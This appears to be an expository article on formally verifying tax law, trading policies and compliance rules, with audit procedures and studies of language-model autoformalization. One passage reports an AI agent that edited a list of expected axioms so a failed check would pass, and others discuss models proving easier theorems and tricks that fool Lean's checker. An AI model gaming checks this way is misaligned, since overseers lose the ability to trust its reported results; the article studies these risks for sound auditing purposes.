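The Mlang team proved in Rocq, then called Coq, that every well-formed expression in M evaluates to something, so their account of the language has no missing cases. Mlang also passed all 476 usable tests that the tax authority's lawyers had written by hand. The team's automatically generated tests then exposed some bugs in Mlang itself.

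None of this work checks the 92,000 lines of rules against the tax statute. Mlang replaces the compiler but not the rules, so it will reproduce any legal mistake in them. The lawyers' tests provide some evidence that the rules are right, but only for the households they cover. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the project's eventual aim as proving the implementation of the tax laws correct. Such a proof would need a formal statement of what the tax laws require, and a lawyer would have to read that statement too.

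Automatic tools can help lawyers decide which cases to check. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that runs a Catala program, records which conditions decided the outcome, and then calculates new inputs that would lead to a different outcome. It generated hundreds of thousands of distinct test cases for programs that implement real French and US laws, in under seven hours of computing time. The tool can find situations in which a program stops because two exceptions conflict, but it cannot determine whether an ordinary-looking answer is legally right. No team of lawyers could review that many answers by hand.

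Practical use lags behind the research. In 2020 the Mlang team announced that the French tax authority was officially moving to their compiler, and expected it to process all French tax returns within a few years. That plan does not show that the authority uses Mlang today. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an independent profile of the Catala language, gives French tax legislation as the language's main focus. *package catala*, a software page from Inria, the French research institute behind the language, calls Catala a research project whose compiler is "yet unstable and lacks some of its features".

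### Open texture and conflicting authorities

Lawyers call a term open-textured when applying it to a new case takes judgement that no definition can replace. "Reasonable" is the standard example, and the Market Access Rule relies on it in the phrase "reasonably designed". A firm can replace the word with a number, such as 10% of its capital, and prove that every order stays below that limit, but the proof does not establish whether 10% is reasonable.

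The main objection to formalizing law more widely is that legal rules can depend on vague terms that require judgment. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from German rules that require hospitals to carry out a minimum number of certain procedures. A hospital below the threshold can remain entitled to carry them out, depending on whether health insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Across four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold hospital sites that were entitled rose from 34% to 64%. A program could compare each hospital's number with the threshold, but it could not have predicted that change. Vagueness may also be deliberate. Layman Allen, who proposed in 1956 that lawyers use symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from statutes, still thought courts should keep some power to fill gaps in legislation.

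Authorities can also disagree about what a rule means, or whether it still applies. In 2008 South Korea's Supreme Court held that an old provision attached to a tax act still applied after the act had been completely rewritten. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that this reading was unconstitutional. The checker would still have accepted a proof based on the Supreme Court's reading after that ruling.

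Bae's case shows that code can be less accurate when it omits such attached provisions. In 2015 South Korea changed the test for whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that affects its taxes and access to subsidies. A transitional provision, which is not in the main text of the statute, let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as code and compared the results with listed companies' own disclosures, using 10,901 yearly records. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A reviewer who checked the code only against the main text could have approved the less accurate version.

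Defenders of formal rules reply that code can mark such questions and leave them to a person. Catala already does this in a modest way. Section 121 depends on which home is someone's "principal residence", which may be hard to decide for a person who divides the year between two houses. The Catala code takes the periods of residence as an input rather than trying to decide this, and the program stops if it needs an input that nobody has supplied.

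Programmers can also check whether a disputed point affects the result. Suppose a claimant has one month from 31 January to file a claim. Because February has no 31st day, the deadline could be rounded down to the last day of February or up to 1 March. A claim filed on 10 February is in time either way, but one filed on 1 March is in time only if the deadline is rounded up. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to the Catala compiler that tries to prove that the choice of rounding cannot change a result. If the proof fails, a lawyer knows which calculation to examine.

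The same approach works for competing interpretations. South Korean authorities have left it unclear whether a company that lost its transitional status in 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. The two readings give different answers for only 189 of Bae's records, so the dispute doesn't affect most companies. In 130 of the 189, the company's disclosure matched Bae's reading that there was no further grace period. This suggests how companies understood the rule, but they could have been mistaken, and only a court can settle the question.

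The reply works only for questions that someone has recognized as open. A translator who sees nothing doubtful about a phrase will not mark it, and the checker will not detect the omission. It also matters who answers a marked question. If the system being assured fills in the "principal residence" input itself, it has made the legal judgement, and the proof relies on that judgement without testing it.

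### Recent uses with language models

Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Checklists*, use a language model to fill in such inputs. Their prototype is for regulators who check products against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. A lawyer and a programmer write the requirements in Catala. The manufacturer answers a questionnaire and uploads technical documents. For each point that depends on the documents, the model returns "true" or "false", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a short justification. The Catala program then combines the answers into a result. A blockchain stores fingerprints of the documents and results so that later changes can be detected.

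The demonstration used an invented gas detector and showed that the parts could work together. It did not measure how often the model reads documents correctly, which matters more than anything the Catala program does afterwards. For example, the Act requires a level of cybersecurity "appropriate" to the risks, and the model would judge from the manufacturer's own documents whether the evidence meets that standard. The prototype instructs the model to answer "false" when evidence is missing. This is cautious when "true" favours the manufacturer, but not when "true" records a problem, such as a known weakness in the product. The system also switches to another company's model when the first is unavailable, so two identical applications could get different answers.

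Bernabei and colleagues write that a machine-checked proof of Catala's compilation process supports the system. The proof covers only the one stage described earlier, not the model's answers.

Other projects have the model do the translation as well. *Closing the Loop* proposes that models translate statutes into an extended form of Catala that can also express obligations and permissions, although researchers have measured substantial error rates in translations of this kind. Luminance, which sells contract-analysis software, announced a product in November 2026 that translates contracts into Lean and uses AI to help build both the formal model and the proofs. To promote it, the company analysed AI developer Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The only account of this analysis is Luminance's press release.

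The analysis concerned who controls Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders, elects four of the seven directors, but Luminance reports that it cannot by itself choose who fills one specified seat of the four. Changing that appointment needs the agreement of a committee or, once the company has issued a certain class of shares, of its employees. If the trust has a free choice for its other three seats, it is one short of a majority. Luminance says the analysis took about 10 minutes and cost around $20.

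The finding is plausible, and a lawyer could reach it by reading the relevant clauses together. Lean checked that the conclusions follow from Luminance's model of the S-1. According to the press release, the model simplifies several things, including employee shares, a three-year time limit and "the special board seat". If that is the seat in the example, the simplification directly affects the main finding. Luminance says its product links each result to the clauses behind it, which would let a customer's lawyers compare the model with the contract. The press release includes no Lean code, so its readers cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic.

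## Auditing the theorem statement

Someone who receives a compliance proof with its Lean code does not have to read the proof, because Lean's kernel checks it. A person still has to read everything that determines what the proved theorem means. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) divides the work this way for research papers in economics and computation: a language model writes the Lean code, Lean checks the proofs, and people check that the formal statements match the paper's claims. An assessor likewise checks that the formal statements match the firm's policy.

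### What a person still has to read

The order of "for every" and "there is" in the theorem deserves special care. "For every command there is an officer who can cancel it" allows a different officer for each command, while "there is an officer who can cancel every command" requires the same officer to be able to cancel all of them. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch of this kind in a Lean version of a theorem about arithmetic progressions. The original theorem requires one constant that works in all cases, but the Lean version makes a weaker claim because it lets the constant vary from case to case.

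A theorem can also look right while one of its definitions is wrong. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, lists eleven warning signs, including a definition that makes the central concept simply `True`. If the trading firm's code defined `Complies` that way, every order would count as compliant, and the theorem statement would look the same as in the correct version. The reader therefore has to trace each name to its definition, then trace the names in that definition, until only names from Lean's standard library and Mathlib remain.

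The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but not the assumptions that the author wrote as premises. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project that turned an unproved result into an explicit premise. Only someone reading the theorem statement would notice that premise. In the same project, an AI agent repairing a failed check edited the list of expected axioms so that the check would pass. An audit found the change 14 minutes later. An assessor should keep the list of permitted axioms where the author of the proof can't edit it.

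Some assumptions concern the environment where the code runs. A proof that code enforces a limit on the running total of orders usually assumes that orders arrive one at a time. Suppose the limit is $50 million, the firm has already committed $44 million, and two orders of $4.9 million reach two copies of the check simultaneously. Each copy calculates a total of $48.9 million and accepts its order, so the firm has now committed $53.8 million. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only orders that arrive one at a time.

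Notation can change the meaning of a statement without changing its text. In this example, the first line redefines `≤` on natural numbers as a relation that always holds:

```
local instance : LE Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
abbrev Complies (order capital : Nat) : Prop := 10 * order ≤ capital
theorem order_ok : Complies 49000000 50000000 := trivial
```

The definition of `Complies` is identical to the correct one, yet Lean accepts the $49 million order, and the proof uses no axioms. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check applies to the statement under the notation in force in the file and its imports. In *FRO's new verifier*, an online discussion among Lean's users and developers, Rute (2025) lists this trick among the known ways to exploit the system.

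Default settings can accidentally do similar damage. If an author misspells `capital` in a theorem's premises, Lean may treat the misspelled word as a new, unrelated variable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends switching off `autoImplicit`, the feature responsible, so that the misspelling produces an error.

### Three faulty versions of the 10% rule

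The rounding version looks closer to the written policy than the correct formula does:

order / capital ≤ 10 / 100

When Lean divides natural numbers, it discards the remainder. The right-hand side is therefore 0, and so is the left-hand side for any order smaller than the firm's capital. An order of $49 million passes against capital of $50 million because 0 ≤ 0. If capital is zero, every order passes, since Lean defines division by zero as 0. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number and proves that 3/2 = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so a rule that an order must leave the firm with a non-negative balance, written as 0 ≤ capital − order, is true of every order.

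The opening-balance version has correct arithmetic but uses a figure that the firm reads once, when the market opens:

10 × order ≤ opening capital

With opening capital of $50 million, ten orders of $4.9 million all pass, although together they commit 98% of the capital. If the formula used remaining capital, the first order would leave $45.1 million and lower the limit to $4.51 million, so the second order would fail. The policy's phrase "available daily capital" could mean either opening or remaining capital, and a proof can't establish which one the firm meant. A firm that wants to cap the total needs the running-total rule described earlier.

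The empty-scope version contains conditions that no order can meet. Suppose the policy covers orders from $500,000 to $20 million, and a committee approves larger ones by hand. The author enters the lower bound in cents and the upper bound in dollars:

if 50,000,000 ≤ order and order ≤ 20,000,000, then 10 × order ≤ capital

No number is both at least 50 million and at most 20 million, so the condition in this version is always false. A conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false, so every order satisfies this version, including one for $5.1 million that the policy forbids. A statement is vacuous when it is true only because its conditions can never be met. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." Lean accepts a proof of this because 4 is not prime.

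Under each faulty version, the kernel would accept a proof that the $4.9 million order complies. The order also complies under the correct version, so a demonstration using it would not reveal the faults.

### The audit procedure

The table shows whether each step of an audit would expose each fault.

| Step | Rounding | Opening balance | Empty scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand the definitions | Yes, if the reader knows how Lean divides | Yes, if the reader asks when the firm reads the figure | Yes, if the reader compares the bounds |
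| 2. Prove that the conditions can be met | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Test known cases | Yes, with the $5.1 million order | Only with a series of orders | Yes, with the $5.1 million order |
| 4. Alter the statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Compare with a second person's version | Yes | Only if that person used remaining capital | Yes |
| 6. Obtain an expert's sign-off | Unlikely | Yes, if someone asks which figure the policy means | Unlikely |

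The auditor can **expand the definitions** by replacing each name in the theorem with its definition, then checking each symbol's number type, its unit, and when the firm reads it. This can expose every fault in the table, but it depends on the auditor's attention. Software can help with arithmetic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that flag risky divisions and subtractions when Lean cannot automatically prove them safe. They ran these and other checkers on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings. The software could certify a fault in 398 of them, such as a counterexample, a vacuous theorem or an unsound axiom. The rest needed a closer look, and some were false alarms.

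To show that the theorem's conditions can be met, the auditor names a specific order and proves that it meets all of them. The order should be an ordinary one that the policy is meant to restrict, such as the one for $5.1 million, because conditions that only an order of $0 can meet are nearly as useless as impossible ones. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a study of formal models of games, tested a separate audit of this kind on six deliberately vacuous theorems. Such theorems can compile normally in Lean, but the audit flagged all six.

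Some premises are too complex for anyone to produce an example that satisfies them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalizes a result in geometry that took theorems from the literature as premises. If one of those theorems were false as formalized, nobody could satisfy the premises and the main result would be vacuous. The project gave an AI agent several hours to find a contradiction, or to prove a result stronger than its authors believed possible. The paper reports two problems: a published statement that was wrong and a formal statement that did not match its source. The project then removed premises one by one by proving them in Lean.

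**Testing known cases.** A compliance officer decides from the written policy which sample orders should pass, before seeing the formal version's results. The auditor then uses Lean to prove that each compliant order complies and that each non-compliant order does not, because failing to prove that an order complies doesn't prove that it breaks the rules. The samples should include an order of exactly $5 million, a case with zero capital and a sequence of at least two orders.

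*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies a similar approach to mathematical formulas by evaluating them at sample points. In one collection, this numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct, and all 41 were defective. In most cases the original mathematics was wrong and the translation reproduced the error. A policy can contain such errors too. The method can miss a fault that affects only unsampled values, such as a formula's stated range being too narrow.

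The auditor can also assign someone to look for flaws in the statement. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) gives this job to a "refuter", which starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. The refuter looks for extreme cases and errors at endpoints and, where possible, writes any counterexample as Lean code that others can run. The paper warns that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence that a statement is true.

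The auditor **alters the statement** so that it should become false, then checks whether the proof still passes. An order of $4.9 million is 9.8% of the firm's capital, so it should fail if the limit drops to 1%. In the rounding version, the order still passes because 1 / 100 is also 0. Loosening the limit to 20% would be uninformative, because the order should pass then too.

Mei and Douglas replace a theorem's whole conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the premises contradict each other. They devised the test after one of their own theorems turned out to be vacuous. The theorem assumed a list of all the zeros of a function in one region, ordered by real part rather than by absolute value as in the source. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come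 first. Every language-model judge in their comparison accepted the statement, and only the vacuity check flagged it. Of the 12 flags such checks raised on 617 statements from research projects, however, 8 were false alarms. Altering a statement also can't reveal an omission, so this step misses the opening-balance fault.

**Compare with a second person's version.** Someone who has not seen the formal statement writes their own from the policy. The auditor then tries to prove that the two are equivalent:

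for every order and every capital: version A holds exactly when version B holds

If one person wrote the rounding version and the other the correct formula, the $5.1 million order is a counterexample to their equivalence. When two versions differ for a good reason, it may be enough to prove that one implies the other. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can accept an altered statement if Lean verifies that it implies a version closer to the source. Someone still has to confirm that the closer version is faithful. For a trading limit, a stricter version is acceptable if the policy permits everything that version permits.

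Comparison is difficult if the two authors define their own data types, because Lean treats two separately declared types called `Order` as different even if they have identical fields. Zhao and colleagues found that a standard equivalence test gave very low scores partly for this reason. The two authors can agree on the types in advance, but then they share any mistakes in them. For example, if the shared record contains only the opening capital, both will probably write the opening-balance version, and the equivalence proof will succeed.

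**The theorem statement needs an expert's sign-off.** Only someone who knows the policy can say whether "available daily capital" means the opening or the remaining figure. Mechanical checks can't replace this judgement. In *Algebraic World Model*, neither of the two checking methods detected errors planted in the rules of a game, or theorems that referred to the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model.

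Reading a formula and approving it is a weak form of sign-off. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, 45% of their answers were correct. Participants tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones. The French law students who certified code without noticing the reversed sign made the same kind of error.

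Experts can also be too generous. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 300 formal statements that experts had labelled, 150 of them as consistent with their sources. They relabelled 56 of those 150 as inconsistent and changed none in the other direction. They did this while evaluating their own tool, and a stricter criterion may explain some of the difference, but the pattern fits the bias that Siu and colleagues found. It would be safer to ask the expert about specific cases, such as whether a second order of $4.9 million should pass, and to record the answers.

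### How much work the audit takes

The most detailed account of the human effort required comes from Succinct, a company that makes software for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the company used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalize the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds this kind of privacy to existing proof systems. The theorems rested on about 30 pages of arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed.

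The work took people one to two times as long as writing the paper. Dalal puts the usual figure at about ten times, even for experts. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and most of the human time went into statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of iterations. The company found three main difficulties:

- Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and most of the time went into making them legible.
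- Claude could not find a good way to formalize some basic concepts, such as an interactive protocol, so people designed them by hand.
- Some errors were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there is", and it defined attackers who knew less than a real attacker would.

Assuming too weak an attacker is an error about the environment. A proof that a system resists such an attacker may be valid but does not establish that the system is secure. A theorem about a trading limit would have the same flaw if it assumed that every order passes through one channel when the agent can use two.

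Claude also built a document that showed each English theorem beside its Lean version, and Dalal says the team found most of these problems only after it had this document. Formalization also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one protocol provides. Dalal recommends that people write the statements and definitions by hand and use the model only for proofs. The time savings are uncertain, because this is a company's informal account of its own product, with no comparison group or record of hours. The reported errors are more useful to an assessor, since the company had no obvious reason to invent them.

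*An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization*, a pilot study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, addresses a narrower risk, that a model will prove an easier theorem than the one it received. For each attempt, the harness stores:

- a digital fingerprint of the prompt
- a transcript of the model's output
- the Lean file and the log from compiling it
- a scan for ways around the proof check
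- a comparison of the theorem and its surrounding definitions with the originals.

The study covered six lemmas about differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. Two models from the GPT-5 family tried each lemma twice. All 24 attempts preserved the theorem and its context, and 21 compiled. Of the three that didn't, one cited a lemma that doesn't exist and two had errors in the proof commands.

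The study describes itself as a test of the method, not the models, and says the models had probably seen similar material in training. The sample is too small to rule out tampering. If the trials were independent, a model that altered one theorem in ten would still have about an 8% chance of leaving all 24 intact. The comparison also assumes the original theorem is correct, so a model could pass by faithfully proving the rounding version of the 10% rule.

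Language models can also review statements, but they have to trade missed errors against false alarms. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Mei and Douglas used combined checks that were stricter than GPT-5.5 alone. On undergraduate problems, 14 of the 153 statements that the combined checks accepted were wrong, compared with 26 of 176 for GPT-5.5. However, the combined checks also flagged 14.7% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 8%.

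Venturim and colleagues show that two models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Their tool, LeanTrail, compares the theorems and definitions in a paper with the Lean code that is supposed to formalize them. It assigned the right status to 91.8% of 98 items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. When Gemini marked an item as fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognized only about half of the complete items. An assessor would prefer GPT-6 Sol's errors because they add work but do not let a faulty statement through. But the sample contained only seven complete items, and Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm every item marked complete. All of these tests used mathematics, so the rates may not apply to company policies.

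### When the statement is too long to read

The 10% rule fits on one line, but Dalal warns that auditing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. A set of trading policies or a tax code could be longer. Software checks a finished proof against a trusted statement file, and Rute expects that even these files will often contain mistakes.

Reviewers can safely skip part of the code. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Compass, starts from a theorem and finds every definition that could affect its meaning. It leaves out anything that appears only inside the proof of a theorem, because the kernel checks that. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a model of random movement, this reduced the list from 227 items to 14. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects that consisted mainly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project that consisted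 mainly of definitions. Limits, exceptions and terms in a policy are all definitions, so a compliance specification will probably resemble the cryptography project. The percentages are based on the number of items rather than hours of reading, and the method assumes that Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct.

An auditor can make the remaining text easier to check by splitting it up. Zhao and colleagues' system divides both the source and the formal statement into objects, conditions and claims, then pairs them. If the source requires x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean version has only x > 0, the system finds no match for the second condition. An auditor could do the same by hand, using a table with one row for each clause of the policy. This reveals missing clauses and lets several people share the reading, but paired clauses can still differ in meaning.

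The auditor can also ask for proofs of short consequences that a compliance officer can read. If the full specification runs to a thousand lines, one such consequence would be:

for every order that the full specification permits: 10 × order ≤ available capital

With this proof, the officer can rely on the 10% limit after reading one line and the definition of available capital, even if nobody has read the rest. But a specification that permitted no orders would also pass, so the auditor should ask for a second proof that it permits an ordinary order, such as the one for $4.9 million.

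Short consequences protect only against failures that someone thought to rule out. The developer of the deposit contract described earlier could prove that the contract always held enough coins, yet a thief could still empty every account.

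## When the model writes the specification

Writing a specification by hand is slow, so a firm may ask a language model to translate its written policy into formal rules. Researchers call this autoformalization. They measure the share of translations that the formal tool accepts as well formed (the compile rate) and the share that mean the same as the source (the faithfulness rate). Translating the 10% rule as order ≤ 10 × capital would compile but would not be faithful. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful.

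Faithfulness is harder to measure. Researchers compare the results with worked examples or have people or other models judge them, and any of these checks can be wrong.

### Tax forms, statutes and contracts

Tax forms are a favourable case, because they spell out most calculations line by line for ordinary taxpayers. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 26 tax forms and their instructions into Lean. Each calculated box became one function, and the whole program was more than 10,000 lines long. They then ran the programs on tax returns prepared by certified accountants and compared the results with the accountants' figures box by box. The table gives the figures for tax year 2025. The last column shows the results after the model saw its errors on a separate set of example returns and revised its program. The researchers tried two repair methods,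 and the column gives the figure for the better one.

| Model | Boxes correct, first attempt | Returns fully correct, first attempt | Returns fully correct, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 99.3% | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.4% | 27.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 17.5% | 95% |

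One mistranslated line can make many returns wrong. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 mistranslated the line that calculates the refund, so every return with a refund came out wrong. Repair can also lower accuracy. GPT-6 got all the 2024 returns right at its first attempt, but only 86.3% with one of the repair methods.

Even the 100% scores have limits, because the test returns covered only about 73% of the programs' branches, which handle alternatives such as filing jointly or separately. The size of the 2025 test is also unclear. The paper gives it as 51 returns, but the percentages in the table's last two columns are all multiples of 2.5, which fits 40 returns.

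Han and colleagues checked a small sample more strictly. For each of 50 functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, they used an AI coding tool either to prove it equivalent to a reference version or to find an input on which the two differed. The tool proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven contained errors by the model. In the seventh case, the error was in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

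Statutes leave more unstated than tax forms do. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic. With up to five attempts to correct the syntax, Claude produced well-formed logic for every rule and GPT-5.2 for all but one. One of the researchers then compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules, judged 21 faithful, and found one wrong detail, such as a limit or a qualifier, in each of the other four. The sample was small and deliberately included many rules that had failed an automatic test, so it does not give an error rate for all 227.

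Contracts gave worse results. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 610 examples based on real non-disclosure agreements. Each example paired a clause with a claim. The models translated the pairs into logic, and an automatic solver called Z3 determined whether the claim followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The reported error rate ranged from 25.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The Claude figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown of Claude's wrong answers adds up to only 12%. After three rounds of repair, Claude's code was always usable, but 28.7% of Llama's was not.

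These rates measure final answers, not whether the translations are faithful. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which proposes a Lean-based check on AI agents' actions, cites research on wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged, so a test based only on verdicts would miss them.

People also disagree about what a contract implies. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim needed an extra assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out every purpose not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A translator who adds that assumption may be making a reasonable legal judgement or inventing a term, and the solver cannot distinguish between the two.

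### Mathematics and software

Mathematical terms have fixed definitions, which makes it easier to judge whether a translation is faithful to the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested translations of 227 university-level textbook statements into Lean. The main system used GPT-5.2, which could search for existing definitions and revise its code in response to Lean's error messages. Of the 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) also passed both model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people reviewed the other 67 that compiled, and a majority found a real error in 54. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore differed in meaning from the original statements.

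Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted on the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. An automated review attributed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the rest to the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it partly assessed its own work, although the researchers had first compared the review method with human labels.

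A model that does well on textbook mathematics may not do as well on law. Claude Opus 5.5 got barely half of the 2025 tax returns fully right on its first attempt. One likely reason is that a tax calculation can depend on a chain of up to 30 steps, while a textbook statement is mostly self-contained.

Access-control policies, which determine who may use which resources in a cloud system, are closer to software specifications. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explained such policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies permit, even when the specification was the model's own explanation. This is consistent with the trouble Succinct had with statements Claude wrote.

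### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells autoformalization as part of a product for controlling what AI systems say. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service uses mathematical techniques to validate text against a customer's policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

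1. A language model translates the policy document into logical rules, with a list of variables and their meanings in English.
2. People can review, test and correct the rules, but this step is optional.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a claim, using the variables from the policy.
4. A solver determines whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

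Translation therefore happens twice, once for the policy and once for each answer. If either translation is unfaithful, the solver's conclusion can be logically correct but wrong about the policy.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits for $0.60 each, in packs of five, and use each one as $1 toward up to half of the admission price. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

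Without credits, the senior would pay $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is too much. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125. The senior can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The solver therefore reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy. Two Claude models that judged the answer without a solver wrongly approved it.

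The verdict depends on how the model translated "final expense". The formal rules apply the tax to what the visitor spends, including the cost of the credits. If the tax applied instead to the full price of $38.125, the visitor would need about $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver would correctly apply whichever reading the model gave it.

### What the 99% claim measures

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeats the figure in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

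An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, do report a figure above 99%, but it measures something they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

This differs from the soundness of a proof checker, which means that nobody can get it to accept a false statement. The researchers tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They made many of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They ran each answer through the service three times, using policy rules that nobody had reviewed.

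| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that should not pass | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was about 42%. A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The advertised figure may come from a different test, but this one does not support a claim of 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses.

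An and colleagues chose soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. That measure is reasonable for customer service, where the chatbot can revise an answer that isn't approved or an employee can take over. But an assessor with an approved answer needs to know how likely the approval is to be right. In this test, 169 of 179 approvals (94.4%) were right.

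That share also depends on how often the assured system is right. Suppose only one answer in ten were correct and the service approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before. Out of 10,000 answers, it would approve about 149 correct ones and 161 incorrect ones. Soundness would still be 98.4%, but more than half of the approvals would be wrong.

### What human review adds

An and colleagues also measured the effect of reviewing the rules. They used an airline's refund policy and 62 test answers, 44 of them correct. Before the review, the service approved 11 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The review took several hours of people's time. The reviewers had kept only about a third of the test answers separate from their work, and the test included only 18 incorrect answers, too few to reveal a rare error.

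The problems they found also arise when people formalize statutes. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes an exception for those denied boarding. The model had translated both as rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other for a passenger who was denied boarding. The policy also says passengers may be refunded when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether this includes those who travelled anyway, which only the airline can settle.

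Reviewing a long policy would take far more work. The service turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that reduce manual effort, but acknowledged that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. The service can also generate test cases from the drafted rules, but it can't generate a test for a clause of the policy that the model left out of those rules.

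### PitCrew's use in financial compliance

PitCrew (2026), a company that sells AI agents to financial firms, reported in a press release that it had encoded 40 policies with Amazon's service and was using them in 10 agents. One agent checks the forms that firms complete to verify a customer's identity. The company says each check now takes minutes instead of three to four hours, and marketing posts now clear compliance review in 30 seconds instead of waiting three days.

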